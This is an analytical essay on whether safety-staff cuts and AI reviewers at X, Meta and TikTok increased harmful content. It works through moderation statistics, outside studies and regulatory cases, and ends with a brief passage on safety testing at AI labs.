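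The harm from a longer wait depends on its length. Researchers writing for LSE found in a simulation that removing a harmful post after 24 hours could still prevent up to half of the harmful posts it would otherwise set off. By that measure, an increase from 3 minutes to 22 would do little harm. Delays of days are worse. *Delayed takedown of illegal content on social media makes moderation ineffective*, another simulation, found that removal works much better within hours.

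### Badly directed teams

The invented example assumed that moderators start with the tweets most worth reviewing. Suppose instead that the same four people review tweets at random. Each sees 1% of the day's tweets and prevents about 10 of the 1,000 interactions, so together they prevent 40. The effect of dismissing one of the four is very different in the two teams:

| | Interactions that remain with four moderators | With three | Increase |
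|---|---|---|---|
| Well-directed team | 70 | 130 | 86% |
| Random review | 960 | 970 | 1% |

An outsider would probably notice the first cut and miss the second. With a better queue, the second team's four moderators could have prevented 930 interactions, but its managers might conclude that they had never needed the fourth moderator, or even the other three. A cut with no visible effect shows that the people who left were achieving little in their assigned work, but they might have achieved much more in other work.

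Twitter's handling of hate speech before the takeover looks more like random review than the work of the well-directed team, since removals didn't depend on severity or reach. Cutting that work would therefore have been hard to detect in measurements of hate speech. But more than half of scams disappeared, so cutting the staff who handled them could have done visible damage that a study of hate speech would miss.

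Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part III* quotes an internal Facebook document that put the company's impact on hate speech at "probably ~3%" in many combinations of language and country. If that means Facebook was removing 3% of hate speech there, dismissing everyone who did this work would have increased the amount left online by only about 3%.

In August 2019 a Facebook employee wrote a note on reducing the cost of hate speech review, which was then over $2 million a week. Aryan, Mukul and Singh report in *As hate content spiked, cost cuts at Facebook hit its review team* that three-quarters of the cost went on content that users or others had flagged, and that reviewers took action on "at best 25%" of it. If every review cost the same, Facebook was spending at least $1.1 million a week on reports that led to no action. The note proposed ignoring reports that looked benign, which would probably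 have done little harm if software could reliably identify benign reports. A Meta spokesperson denied that the note called for budget cuts and said that hours spent on hate speech had risen every year.

The note also gives a reason why the marginal value of a moderator varies so much by language. According to the text quoted in Thalen's *Leaked docs show how Facebook tries to keep costs down*, hate speech was Facebook's most expensive problem because it needed local-language reviewers all over the world. A moderator who speaks only Spanish can't review Bulgarian posts. The Media Leader reported that X had about as many moderators for Italian as for Bulgarian, despite 78 times as many posts in Italian, so another Italian speaker would probably have prevented more harm than another Bulgarian speaker. But dismissing the only Bulgarian speaker would leave no human reviewer who knows the language.

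The number of actions a moderation team takes doesn't measure how well it chooses them. In *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation*, Tessa, Tardelli and colleagues (2026) simulated a platform of 10,000 users and compared ways of choosing between warnings, reduced visibility, removals and bans. The best method took about 56,000 actions, and the runner-up took 72,000. Almost every method brought harmful content down to the target, and the best ones did better mainly because they drove fewer users away.

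Better decisions about which posts to review, and when, can replace a substantial number of reviewers. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025), by Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, two of whom work at Meta, studies the order in which people should review posts. In its small example, one reviewer can check one post per period, and a text post and a video arrive each period. If not reviewed, a text post gets 10 views in total, half the videos get 3, and the other half get 27. Common ranking rules put the new video first because its expected 15 views exceed the text post's 10. Reviewing the text post first, waiting one period, and then reviewing the video only if it has taken off reduces the average number of harmful views per period from 10 to 8.

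Gocmen and colleagues tested a practical version of the new ranking method using real viewing figures from YouTube and made-up probabilities that each video broke the rules. It prevented as many harmful views as existing methods with 11–20% fewer reviewer hours. With the same number of hours, it reduced harmful views by at least 3.6%. A platform that kept its old ranking might therefore need 12–25% more reviewer hours for a reduction in harmful views that could be as small as 3.6%, which illustrates diminishing returns.

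If the same saving were possible at X, a better queue would have saved the work of 250 to 460 of its 2,294 moderators in late 2023. Safety engineers build these queues, and X had already cut its safety engineers by 80%.

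## Meta and TikTok: replacing reviewers with AI

In the simulation by Tonneau and colleagues, software chose which tweets to review and people made the decisions. Meta and TikTok now let software make many of those decisions too, and have cut safety staff while doing so.

At Meta, it is easy to confuse three changes:

- **Looser rules and less automatic detection (January 2025).** Meta relaxed its hateful conduct policy. It also stopped using software to search for many of the less severe violations and left users to report them.
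- **AI in place of reviewers (from March 2026).** Meta began moving work from outside contractors to newer AI systems without changing its rules.
- **Staff cuts (May 2026).** Meta laid off a tenth of its employees, reportedly including integrity staff.

Nearly all the outside research covers 2025, so it is evidence about the looser rules and reduced detection. The only evidence about the effects of the layoffs and the new AI comes from Meta's own figures and its employees' accounts.

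### Violent content on Facebook

Meta regularly estimates the prevalence of violent and graphic content.

| Quarter | Prevalence on Facebook | Meta's main explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| January to March 2025 | 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and efforts to reduce mistaken removals |
| April to June 2025 | Higher (no figure in Meta's summary) | Efforts to reduce mistaken removals |
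| July to September 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Better reviewer training, which changed how reviewers label samples |
| October to December 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection software |
| April to June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

If the figures are comparable, users went from seeing this material in six or seven of every 10,000 views to 20 or 21. The rate had already reached 19 to 20 by the third quarter of 2025, so neither the AI systems that Meta announced in March 2026 nor the May 2026 layoffs can explain that rise.

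The January 2025 changes probably explain some of the increase. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributed that quarter's increase to the changes the company had made to reduce mistakes. Meta had no obvious reason to blame its own changes if it had another explanation. It also reported that weekly enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by more than 75%. YouTube faced the same tradeoff in 2020, but Meta chose to leave more harmful posts up.

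### When the labels change

The later figures are harder to interpret because Meta changed how it labels the samples behind them. The result depends on two kinds of labelling error as well as on what users see:

*measured prevalence ≈ true prevalence × share of violations that labellers recognise + share of acceptable views that they label as violations*

Suppose a sample of 100,000 views includes 200 views of violent content. If reviewers recognise 90 of them, measured prevalence is 0.09%. If better training helps them recognise 190, it rises to 0.19%, although users are seeing the same content as before. Reviewers can also raise the figure by wrongly labelling acceptable content as violent. Doing this once in every 1,000 acceptable views adds about 0.1 percentage points, which is more than the whole prevalence figure for late 2024.

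Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes that quarter's rise in violent content "largely" to better training and review procedures. If so, reviewers had been missing violations in earlier samples, and the late 2024 figure was too low. The true increase since then would be well under threefold. Some of the rise may still be real, but Meta did not estimate how much.

The figures for bullying and harassment on Facebook have the same problem. Prevalence rose from 0.06–0.07% in late 2024 to 0.07–0.08% in the first quarter of 2025. It rose again in the third quarter. Meta again gave labelling as the main reason, but its summary included no percentage.

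Another break in the series came just as AI began to replace reviewers. In March 2026, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that the company was using AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. Those reports show violent content rising to 0.20–0.21%, and some of that rise could come from the new labelling method.

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) says prevalence rose by 0.05 percentage points on both Facebook and Instagram, from 0.09–0.10% to 0.14–0.15%. Meta attributes the increase to world events. A war or a widely filmed attack could raise both figures at once, but so could a change in labelling or a loss of reviewers, because the two apps share moderators.

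Meta also reported that the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, though the new measurement method makes this figure uncertain too. It credits large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, with finding posts that its older systems missed. Meta has tended to credit falls in prevalence to its technology and to blame increases on labelling or outside events. The main exception is its admission about the second quarter of 2025. Each explanation may be correct, but outsiders cannot check.

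### Fewer removals and fewer mistakes

In late 2025, Meta began publishing its worldwide enforcement precision, the share of removals it judges to have been correct. Precision was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, and about 91% and 92% by the middle of 2026. The later figures cover the first months of the switch to AI and the weeks after the layoffs, so this comparison is the best available evidence that AI has not made removals less accurate overall.

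Precision doesn't count the harmful posts that nobody removed, and there may be many more of those. Meta's software removed 35 million pieces of content in the six months before the January 2025 changes and 17.2 million in the six months after, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* (2026). User reports rose only from 3 million to 3.5 million. Even if all the additional reports had led to removals, they would have made up for less than 3% of the drop.

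An invented example shows how a company can halve its removals and make 75% fewer mistakes:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 1,000 | 500 |
| Wrongly removed | 200 | 50 |
| Correctly removed | 800 | 450 |
| Precision | 80% | 90% |

The company has avoided removing 150 acceptable posts, but it has also left up 350 harmful posts that it would previously have removed. Meta could truthfully report the improvement in precision without mentioning those 350 posts.

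### Threats against members of Congress

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) tried to measure how much abuse stayed up on Facebook. For *Safety Off*, published in June 2026, it used two OpenAI language models to identify abuse in nearly 8 million comments directed at 100 members of Congress, 50 from each party. Abusive comments rose from 24,000 in the six months before the January 2025 changes to 78,000 in the six months after, according to Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen* (2026).

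But the total number of comments also rose, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million. Dividing by those totals makes the increase much smaller:

| Comments | Before | After | Growth in number | Per 10,000 comments, before | Per 10,000 comments, after | Growth in rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All abusive | 24,000 | 78,000 | 3.3 times | 109 | 139 | 1.3 times |
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 4.2 times | 8 | 14 | 1.7 times |
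| Hate | 6,900 | 30,000 | 4.3 times | 31 | 54 | 1.7 times |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 2.5 times | 71 | 71 | None |

If the rate of abuse had stayed the same, 5.6 million comments would have included about 61,000 abusive ones. So about 37,000 of the 54,000 additional abusive comments came from people commenting more, and about 17,000 came from a higher rate of abuse. Bullying grew only as fast as comments overall, and threats against Donald Trump, which rose from 800 to 1,900, grew slightly more slowly.

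Meta may be responsible for some of the growth in comments, because in the same period it stopped limiting political posts in people's feeds and began recommending them more. Trump also took office on 20 January 2025, 13 days after Meta announced its new rules, and a new president gives voters many reasons to write to Congress, and to do so angrily, whatever Facebook's policies are. Comments to the same lawmakers on YouTube over those months would help show how much of the increase was specific to Facebook.

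Classification errors probably don't explain the higher rate. *Safety Off* reports an accuracy of about 79% after manual checks. This probably means that about 79% of the flagged comments really were abusive, since a 21% error rate across all comments would mean over 1.6 million wrong labels, and the models flagged only about 102,000 comments as abusive. If that share was the same in both periods, the ratios in the table don't change. For errors to explain the whole increase in the rate of abuse, about 95% of flagged comments would have to have been abusive before January 2025 and only 74% afterwards. Such a large drop seems unlikely, even though political language changed with the new president.

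An earlier study put too little weight on the total number of comments. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, studied comments to 30 Jewish members of Congress between 1 January and 7 April 2025. Its *Nearly Five-Fold Increase in Antisemitic Harassment on Facebook* (2025) reports that antisemitic comments rose from 6.5 a day to almost 30 after 4 February. Total comments increased eightfold on the same date. By those numbers, the antisemitic share fell from roughly 1.0% to 0.6%, although ADL describes the proportions as relatively consistent.

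ADL concludes that Meta was reducing all its moderation, but less moderation can't explain an eightfold rise in ordinary comments, since Meta had not been removing seven out of every eight of them. The timing also fits poorly, because most of the "before" period came after Meta had announced the new rules.

Surveys of users are even weaker evidence. UltraViolet's *New Report Finds Increase in Harmful Content on Meta Platforms* (2025) presents three campaign groups' survey of 7,000 users, most of them women and LGBTQ people. Answers collected after a rule change can show what people think has happened, but they don't measure whether harmful content increased.

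Meta replied to CCDH that "the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase throughout 2025", according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). The company added that it could not address the study's claims because it had not received the report in advance. According to Ynetnews, WIRED reported that Meta had received examples of the comments.

Both findings could be true. If people viewed each of the 54,000 additional abusive comments 1,000 times, and Facebook had 10 trillion content views in those six months, the comments would add 54 million views, or about 0.0005 percentage points of prevalence. Meta publishes prevalence to the nearest hundredth of a point, so the company-wide average can stay flat while a hundred people receive four times as many threats.

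The looser rules could also hide an increase, because CCDH counted harmful stereotypes as hate and Meta's relaxed policy may allow some of them.

That explanation doesn't work for violent threats, which Meta still bans. Many of the comments CCDH highlighted reportedly disappeared shortly before the study came out. If Meta removed them, they broke its current rules and its systems had missed them for almost a year or longer. Together with the higher rate of threats per comment, this is fairly good evidence that Meta was leaving up material it meant to remove. But the evidence is about the reduced detection of 2025, when most of the reviewers were still there.

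### How accurate the new AI is

Meta has reported a smaller advantage for its AI over human reviewers as the tests have become broader. In December 2025, it reported that the latest language models had outperformed both its older software and its reviewers at spotting fake celebrity accounts. In March 2026, it reported that AI caught twice as many posts soliciting sex as its review teams did, with an error rate more than 60% lower. The AI also found 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details that no review team had caught.

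By November 2026 the average figures were 13% fewer mistakes and 10% more violations found, according to a statement to the Guardian quoted in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026). Meta had probably announced its best results first. A modest average advantage is believable, because models have improved a great deal since the 2025 study in which professional reviewers outperformed them.

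Suppose human reviewers correctly remove 1,000 posts and wrongly remove 100, for a precision of about 91%. An AI with Meta's average advantage would correctly remove 1,100 and wrongly remove 87, for a precision of about 93%.

An average can hide serious problems in some languages, though. An AI that made 20% fewer mistakes than people in nine-tenths of its work and 50% more in the other tenth would make 13% fewer mistakes overall (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.87), assuming people were equally accurate in both. Meta says its new systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. That figure doesn't measure how accurate the systems are in each language, which Meta has not published.

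Even with a lower error rate, AI can also make more mistakes than people if it reviews more posts. If it reviewed twice as many as people did, a 13% lower error rate would still mean 74% more mistakes. Software errors can spread quickly, too. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of posts that Meta removed by mistake.

### What Meta's employees describe

Several Meta employees told the Guardian in November 2026 that the AI often misses nuance, particularly outside English, and takes down posts it shouldn't. They also said users have a harder time getting mistakes corrected. One described trying to contact colleagues about a problem and finding that their teams no longer existed.

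Dupré writes that some of the "skeleton teams" have half or two-thirds of their staff left, but according to the Guardian passage that Heer quotes, they lost that share. A team of 30 that lost two-thirds of its staff would have 10 people left, not the 20 that Dupré's wording implies.

These accounts come from a few unnamed people, and staff who deal with difficult cases see an unusual number of failures, so they can't establish how often the AI is wrong. They are better evidence of how the company handles mistakes, because employees know first-hand whether there is still a team to call.

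They are also compatible with Meta's test results, because an AI can be better than reviewers on an average post and still be worse on the hard ones. In its March announcement, Meta promised to deploy AI only where it consistently outperformed existing methods and to keep people for the hard decisions, including appeals over disabled accounts and reports to the police. If the employees are right, Meta cut some of the people it needed for those decisions. A contractor who checks obvious spam is easier to replace than an employee who can interpret a rule or reverse a decision, as the Knin case showed.

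*Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) cites an Axios report that AI already did half of Meta's content review in June. Meta's reported goal of automating 90% of the review work for some formats wouldn't justify cutting 90% of the reviewers. Suppose 90 of every 100 reviews take one minute each and the other 10 take five minutes each, for a total of 140 minutes. If AI takes over the 90 easy reviews, 50 minutes of work remain, so the company still needs about 36% of its reviewers.

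Meta's leaders planned large cuts before they knew how well AI would work. *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI*, a Reuters investigation, traces the plan to a January 2026 retreat where executives discussed having AI do much of the company's daily work. They considered shrinking many teams by as much as 60%. Zuckerberg called off the second wave of layoffs the night before the first. By then, employees were in revolt and internal data suggested that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, weren't delivering the expected productivity gains.

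InternetUA's *Цукерберг хотів скоротити 60% працівників Meta і замінити їх ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the investigation, gives more of the internal figures. Changes to Meta's code rose 220% in a year, but new or updated features that reached users rose only 36%. Major technical incidents and possible data leaks increased 40%, and the time staff spent fixing them 70%.

The investigation concerns the company as a whole, and most of these figures describe software engineering, so they are weak evidence about whether AI can review posts. They do show that Meta was willing to plan cuts based on expected performance, and that a large increase in AI output can come with a much smaller increase in useful results. A count of posts that AI has reviewed would likewise be a poor measure of useful results.

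### TikTok

TikTok's cuts are harder to study than Meta's because the company both automated work and moved it between offices. In August 2025 it announced a reorganisation that put 439 trust and safety jobs in London at risk. Former moderators there allege that TikTok dismissed them to stop them from gaining union recognition, which the company denies. If they are right, the cut is poor evidence that TikTok considered its software ready to replace them.

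The UK House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee questioned TikTok about its safety work and asked whether there was more or less misinformation on the platform than a year earlier. In a letter of April 2026, TikTok (2026) answered with the number of videos it had removed:

| | October to December 2024 | October to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All videos removed | 153.1 million | 175.3 million |
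| Removed videos as a share of those published | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Misinformation videos removed | 1.3 million | 2.8 million |
| Removed proactively | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| Removed within 24 hours | 87.8% | 93.7% |
| Removed before anyone watched | 80.1% | 93.0% |

The last three rows are about misinformation. Removal figures don't answer the committee's question, and TikTok acknowledged in the letter that they change for many reasons.

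People also published far more videos. The totals and percentages imply a rise from about 22 billion to 35 billion, although rounding means the growth could be anywhere from 35% to 90%. TikTok removed about six of every 100,000 published videos for misinformation in late 2024 and about eight in late 2025. That rate rose by about a third, while the number of misinformation removals more than doubled.

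Some evidence suggests that TikTok's detection became faster. TikTok removed many more videos overall, yet the number of misinformation videos it removed only after someone had watched them fell from about 258,000 to 196,000. But the number that stayed up for more than 24 hours rose from about 158,000 to 177,000. Software may have become much better at catching familiar falsehoods at upload, while harder cases still took time.

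"Removed proactively" means that TikTok acted before a user reported the video, so the 99.2% is a share of the videos TikTok removed, not of all the misinformation on the platform. The figure would be 99.2% if TikTok removed 992 videos before any user report and eight after one, whether it missed ten other videos or 10,000. The letter also has no figures on wrongful removals or successful appeals. A filter that blocked many acceptable videos at upload would improve all three percentages.

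The comparison ends in December 2025, before the July 2026 cuts in Singapore and Dublin, so it can't show their effects. TikTok told the committee that it spent $2 billion on trust and safety in 2025 but did not separate spending on people from spending on software. The letter doesn't break down its results by language, so it can't show the effect of TikTok's cut in Danish-speaking moderators.

The letter is more specific about authority. The head of trust and safety reports directly to TikTok's chief executive, and the department is solely responsible for deciding what the platform permits and how to enforce its rules. That gives the department real power over content, but not necessarily the power to delay a new product, which Twitter's safety team lacked when the company launched paid verification.

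### How to tell whether AI replaced the lost work

A platform would need to count both the harmful posts its systems miss and the acceptable posts they remove. It could take a random sample of all posts, including those that no user or software had flagged, and have independent experts label them under a fixed version of the rules. It would have to report the results separately for each language and type of harm, because a good average could hide the failures that Meta's employees describe. Rare harms such as violent threats would need a larger sample, or one that includes more of the posts most likely to contain them.

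Meta could make its prevalence figures comparable over time by having its current labellers, human or AI, relabel a sample from late 2024. If they found a prevalence of 0.15% instead of the original 0.06–0.07%, most of the apparent increase in violent content would be due to a change in labelling, whereas 0.07% would mean the increase was real.

A platform could separate the effect of AI from that of outside events by switching some languages to AI review before others. Suppose Meta switches Polish in January and Czech in July, and by June the share of harmful posts it misses has risen from 20% to 26% in Polish and from 21% to 23% in Czech. Subtracting the two-point rise in Czech from the six-point rise in Polish gives an estimated effect of four percentage points, provided that nothing else affected only one of the two languages. Meta could still do this, because it plans to introduce its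 systems over several years.

The platform would also have to publish reviewer hours by language, including contractors. Otherwise an outsider couldn't tell whether AI had replaced reviewers or was being used alongside just as many of them. Meta's European reports provide only a partial baseline from before the switch, because they give the number of reviewers rather than their hours.

Appeals need human reviewers who don't see the AI's decision before making their own. The platform should publish how long users wait, how often they win, and how many appeals it never decides. Without those figures, a platform that dismissed its appeals staff could look as accurate as Facebook did in 2020.

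## What regulators found after the cuts

Regulators can demand internal documents that researchers never see, so they are well placed to judge whether a company kept enough safety staff. In the main cases against X and Meta, no regulator has yet ruled that either company had too few.

| Case | Rule | Outcome so far | Role of staffing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU against X, fine of December 2025 | Deceptive design, advertising archive, data for researchers | €120 million fine, under appeal | None |
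| EU against X, open since December 2023 | Handling of illegal content | No finding | Part of the investigation |
| EU against Meta, December 2026 | Reducing the risk of scam advertisements | Preliminary finding of a breach | Part of one suggested remedy |
| Australia, notice on online hate | Duty to answer the regulator | Formal notification of non-compliance | Subject of some questions |
| Australia, notice on child sexual exploitation | Duty to answer the regulator | A$610,500 penalty | Subject of some questions |
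| US inquiry into Twitter | Privacy order of 2022 | Staff prevented a violation | Authority rather than numbers |

One reason is that the DSA sets no minimum number of moderators. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) explains that the law requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks" such as the spread of illegal content. A company that halves its staff breaks this rule only if its precautions become inadequate, which is harder to prove than a missing feature.

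### The EU's fine on X

The European Commission fined X on 5 December 2025, in its first decision that a company had broken the DSA. Pingen (2026), in *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*, lists three violations:

- **Verification badges.** Anyone could pay for a blue check mark without a meaningful identity check, so the badge misled users about who was behind an account.
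- **Advertising archive.** X's public record of advertisements lacked key information, such as who had paid, and was hard to access.
- **Data for researchers.** X did not give researchers effective access to public data.

None of these involved the number of moderators. Losing most of its safety engineers may have made it harder for X to build a decent archive, but the Commission did not cite this as a cause. The failure on research data was at least partly a choice, because X's terms of service prohibited researchers from collecting public posts with their own software.

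Twitter's safety team advised against launching paid verification in November 2022, but the company went ahead. Three years later, the European Commission found that the badges exposed users to scams, including impersonation fraud (Pingen, 2025, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). X had changed the product in the meantime, so the fine doesn't prove that every warning was right. But a safety team with the power to delay a launch might have prevented this costly decision.

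X appealed to the EU's General Court on 16 February 2026. It argues that the fine violated its right to due process and suggests that the Commission was biased, according to ADF International (2026), a legal advocacy group that supports the case. In September the US government asked to join on X's side. The U.S. Department of Justice objects to the Commission holding Musk personally liable and taking his other companies into account (*United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp*, 2026). The Commission responded that it had "a lot of evidence" and would defend the fine in court (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026). The appeal is still pending. A win for X on any of these grounds would remove the fine but wouldn't show that the badges were harmless.

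X also has to fix the problems. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for the archive and research data, which would give eligible researchers free access and end the ban on collecting posts. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) acknowledges that the board of national regulators had called the plan insufficient, mainly because its audit measures were weak. X has until mid-January 2027 to carry out the plan. Researchers might then be able to count hateful posts again.

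### The open case on illegal content

Part of the investigation that led to the fine deals directly with staffing. When the Commission opened the investigation in December 2023, it said it would examine how X handles reports of illegal posts, "including in light of X's content moderation resources", according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act*.

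In May 2024 the European Commission demanded internal documents on X's content moderation resources. X had just disclosed that it had cut its moderators by almost 20% since its previous report and reduced its coverage from 11 EU languages to 7 (European Commission, *Commission requests information from X on decreasing content moderation resources*, 2024). The cuts continued after the demand, and by late 2025 X had fewer than half as many moderators as in November 2023.

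In January 2026, the Commission extended its 2023 case to cover more of X's recommendation systems and opened a separate investigation into Grok, the chatbot built into X (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Grok investigation was still undecided on 3 December 2026, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). The Commission has not announced a finding on illegal content either, three years after it opened that case.

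### Scam advertisements on Meta

Of these cases, the one against Meta comes closest to a finding on staffing. On 3 December 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements, which had been shown billions of times in the EU. One of its six examples of what Meta should do was to give human reviewers "adequate training and resources" to recognise and act on these advertisements.

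This implies that the reviewers lacked something, but it doesn't specify whether that was people, time or instruction. Most of the other suggestions concern different weaknesses. For example, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) calls for Meta to check who its advertisers are and criticises it for not detecting fake accounts that post scam advertisements in bulk. If Meta keeps accepting advertisers without checking them, extra reviewers will spend much of their time removing advertisements that the same scammers can post again.

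The finding is also weak evidence of the effect of Meta's recent cuts. The Commission opened the case in April 2024, two years before Meta's May 2026 layoffs, and it believes the risk stayed much the same across Meta's first four annual risk assessments. Without an earlier figure to compare with the billions of views, nobody can tell whether exposure rose when staff left. Meta can still contest the finding before the Commission makes a final decision.

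### Australia: unable or unwilling to answer?

The Australian cases concern a different duty. Under Australia's Online Safety Act, the regulator eSafety can require a company to describe what it does to keep users safe.

X's answers to the June 2023 notice on online hate were incomplete. X supplied more information after the deadline, and eSafety took this into account when it decided to give X a formal notification that it had not complied. X did report that it had nobody working solely on hateful conduct before or after the takeover, because a broader team covered it. It also reported that it had disbanded its Trust and Safety Council, a group of outside advisers, in December 2022 without replacing it.

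The A$610,500 penalty came from an earlier notice about child sexual exploitation, which eSafety had sent to Twitter in February 2023. The regulator imposed the penalty that October because the company had left some questions blank and given incomplete or inaccurate answers to others. X had not said how quickly it responded to reports of child sexual exploitation, and it had not adequately answered a question about how many safety and public policy staff it still had.

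X did not pay, and eSafety took it to court in December 2023. X argued that it never had to answer the notice because eSafety had sent it to Twitter Inc., which ceased to exist when it merged into X Corp. in March 2023. The Federal Court rejected this argument in October 2024, and the Full Federal Court dismissed X's appeal in July 2025.

Loss of staff could explain some of the poor answers, since public policy staff normally deal with regulators and X had cut most of them. The late answers on online hate fit this explanation fairly well. X evidently had at least some of the missing information, so it may have answered late because too few people were left to collect it.

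A shortage of policy staff is a less convincing explanation for X's response to the notice on child sexual exploitation. Counting the remaining staff takes much less work than most of what eSafety asked for, and a shortage doesn't explain why X fought the duty to answer through two courts. Still, X's lawyers may have come up with the merger argument later, so it doesn't prove that X had decided from the start not to cooperate. Google, which had far more employees, received a formal warning in the same round for answers that were too general, so a company can evidently answer badly without losing most of its policy team.

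X probably had both problems. The distinction matters more for predicting what would help than for judging the company, because hiring more policy staff would speed up answers only if the company wanted to give them.

### The employees who limited access to user data

The US case concerns what a few employees did during the cuts. In 2022 Twitter had settled a privacy case with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The settlement order bars the company from misrepresenting its privacy practices and requires it to run a privacy programme, according to MediaPost's *Twitter Staff Defied Musk To Protect Users' Privacy, FTC Says*.

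Late that year Musk invited outside writers to go through internal records for a series of articles known as the Twitter Files. In a February 2024 letter to Congress, quoted by the Sun Journal, FTC Chair Lina Khan wrote that Musk had told employees to take actions that "would have violated the FTC's Order". She wrote that longtime information security employees stepped in, and the writers had to work with employees who looked things up for them instead of getting direct access to Twitter's systems. The FTC concluded that the staff had prevented a breach of the order, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported.

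The word "defied" in MediaPost's headline is a little strong, because the employees found a safer way to do what Musk wanted and the writers still got material for their articles.

This is good evidence that the authority safety staff have can matter more than how many there are. A small group prevented a violation that thousands of moderators could not have stopped, because the moderators didn't control access to the systems and had no reason to know what the order required.

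A few weeks earlier, the safety team had lost its argument with Musk over paid verification. The security staff may have succeeded where the safety team failed because they had a legal order behind them, while the safety team had only its own predictions. But the security staff were also asking for less. They wanted to change how Musk's plan was carried out, whereas the safety team opposed launching a product he wanted. Two cases aren't enough to tell which difference mattered more.

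Khan gave this account while defending the FTC against House Republicans who accused it of harassing Musk, so she had a reason to emphasise that the investigation had been necessary. By then the FTC had sent Twitter more than 350 requests for information, according to CyberScoop's *FTC faces pressure from Twitter, Republicans over privacy investigation*.

In a July 2023 court filing, the company had accused the FTC of overreach and asked a judge to end the order and stop the agency from questioning Musk under oath. The filing cited David Roque, a partner at Ernst & Young, the firm assessing Twitter's privacy programme. He had testified that he felt "as if the FTC was trying to influence the outcome" before the work had begun, Fox News reported. A federal magistrate judge turned the company down in November 2023.

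If Roque was right, the FTC put improper pressure on an outside assessor, which would be a reason to distrust that assessment. But it would have little bearing on whether employees restricted the writers' access. The company objected to how the FTC behaved, and its objections don't contradict Khan's account of what the staff did.

### Why findings are a poor measure of harm

Regulatory findings arrive late. Twitter launched paid verification in November 2022, and the EU fined the company over it 37 months later. The EU issued no decisions against X in 2023 or 2024, when the company cut more than a thousand moderators, and one in 2025, so counting decisions by year would make 2025 look like the year things went wrong. The case on illegal content has run so long that even a clear finding might describe a team that no longer exists.

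Findings also depend on what the law requires. A platform can break the law with a bad advertising archive, or comply with every reporting duty, whether hate speech is rising or falling. Scott and Jahangir (2026) point out in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that even the risk assessments and audits the DSA requires don't address whether companies are keeping users safe. The Commission fined the Chinese shopping site AliExpress €550 million in a case about illegal and unsafe products, more than four times as much as it fined X, but the larger fine doesn't show that AliExpress has the weaker safety team.

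A company's record also depends on whether it settles. The same day the Commission fined X, it closed a case about TikTok's advertising archive without a fine because TikTok had made binding commitments to improve the archive. According to CNA's *Meta avoids EU fine after pledge to make reporting illicit posts easier* (2026), Meta avoided a fine in November 2026 by promising to simplify the process for reporting illegal posts, which could previously take up to 20 clicks.

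Suppose one company commits ten violations. Regulators investigate four, and the company settles three, which leaves one finding. A second company commits five violations. Regulators also investigate four, but the company settles none, which leaves four findings. The second company has four times as many findings as the first, with half as many violations.

Politics may also affect the numbers. Vergnolle writes that European regulators are under intense pressure from the US government to scale back enforcement, in which case some violations will never lead to a finding. X claims that the regulators are biased against it, which would mean that some findings are undeserved.

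The information that regulators collect during an inquiry can be more useful than their verdict. The best public figures on X's staff cuts come from the Australian inquiry into online hate, which ended with a formal notification and no fine.

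## Safety staff at AI labs: what the cases show

Content moderation is high-volume work on harms that happen every day. Safety staff at AI labs do some similar work when they build filters against misuse. They also research how to control future models, test new models before release and advise on whether to launch them. Some of the harms they try to prevent are rare, and some have never happened.

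OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company assessed how dangerous its new model, GPT-6 Astra, would be as a hacking tool. The model first got a perfect score on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. It might have seen the answers during training, so staff built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Experts then had the model attack a well-protected browser and operating system, where it found unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, which requires stronger safeguards under the company's rules.

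Tests like these depend on a few people who know how to attack a browser. A lab that lost them might get no usable result, while a platform that loses one moderator out of a thousand reviews slightly fewer posts.

### Which platform findings carry over

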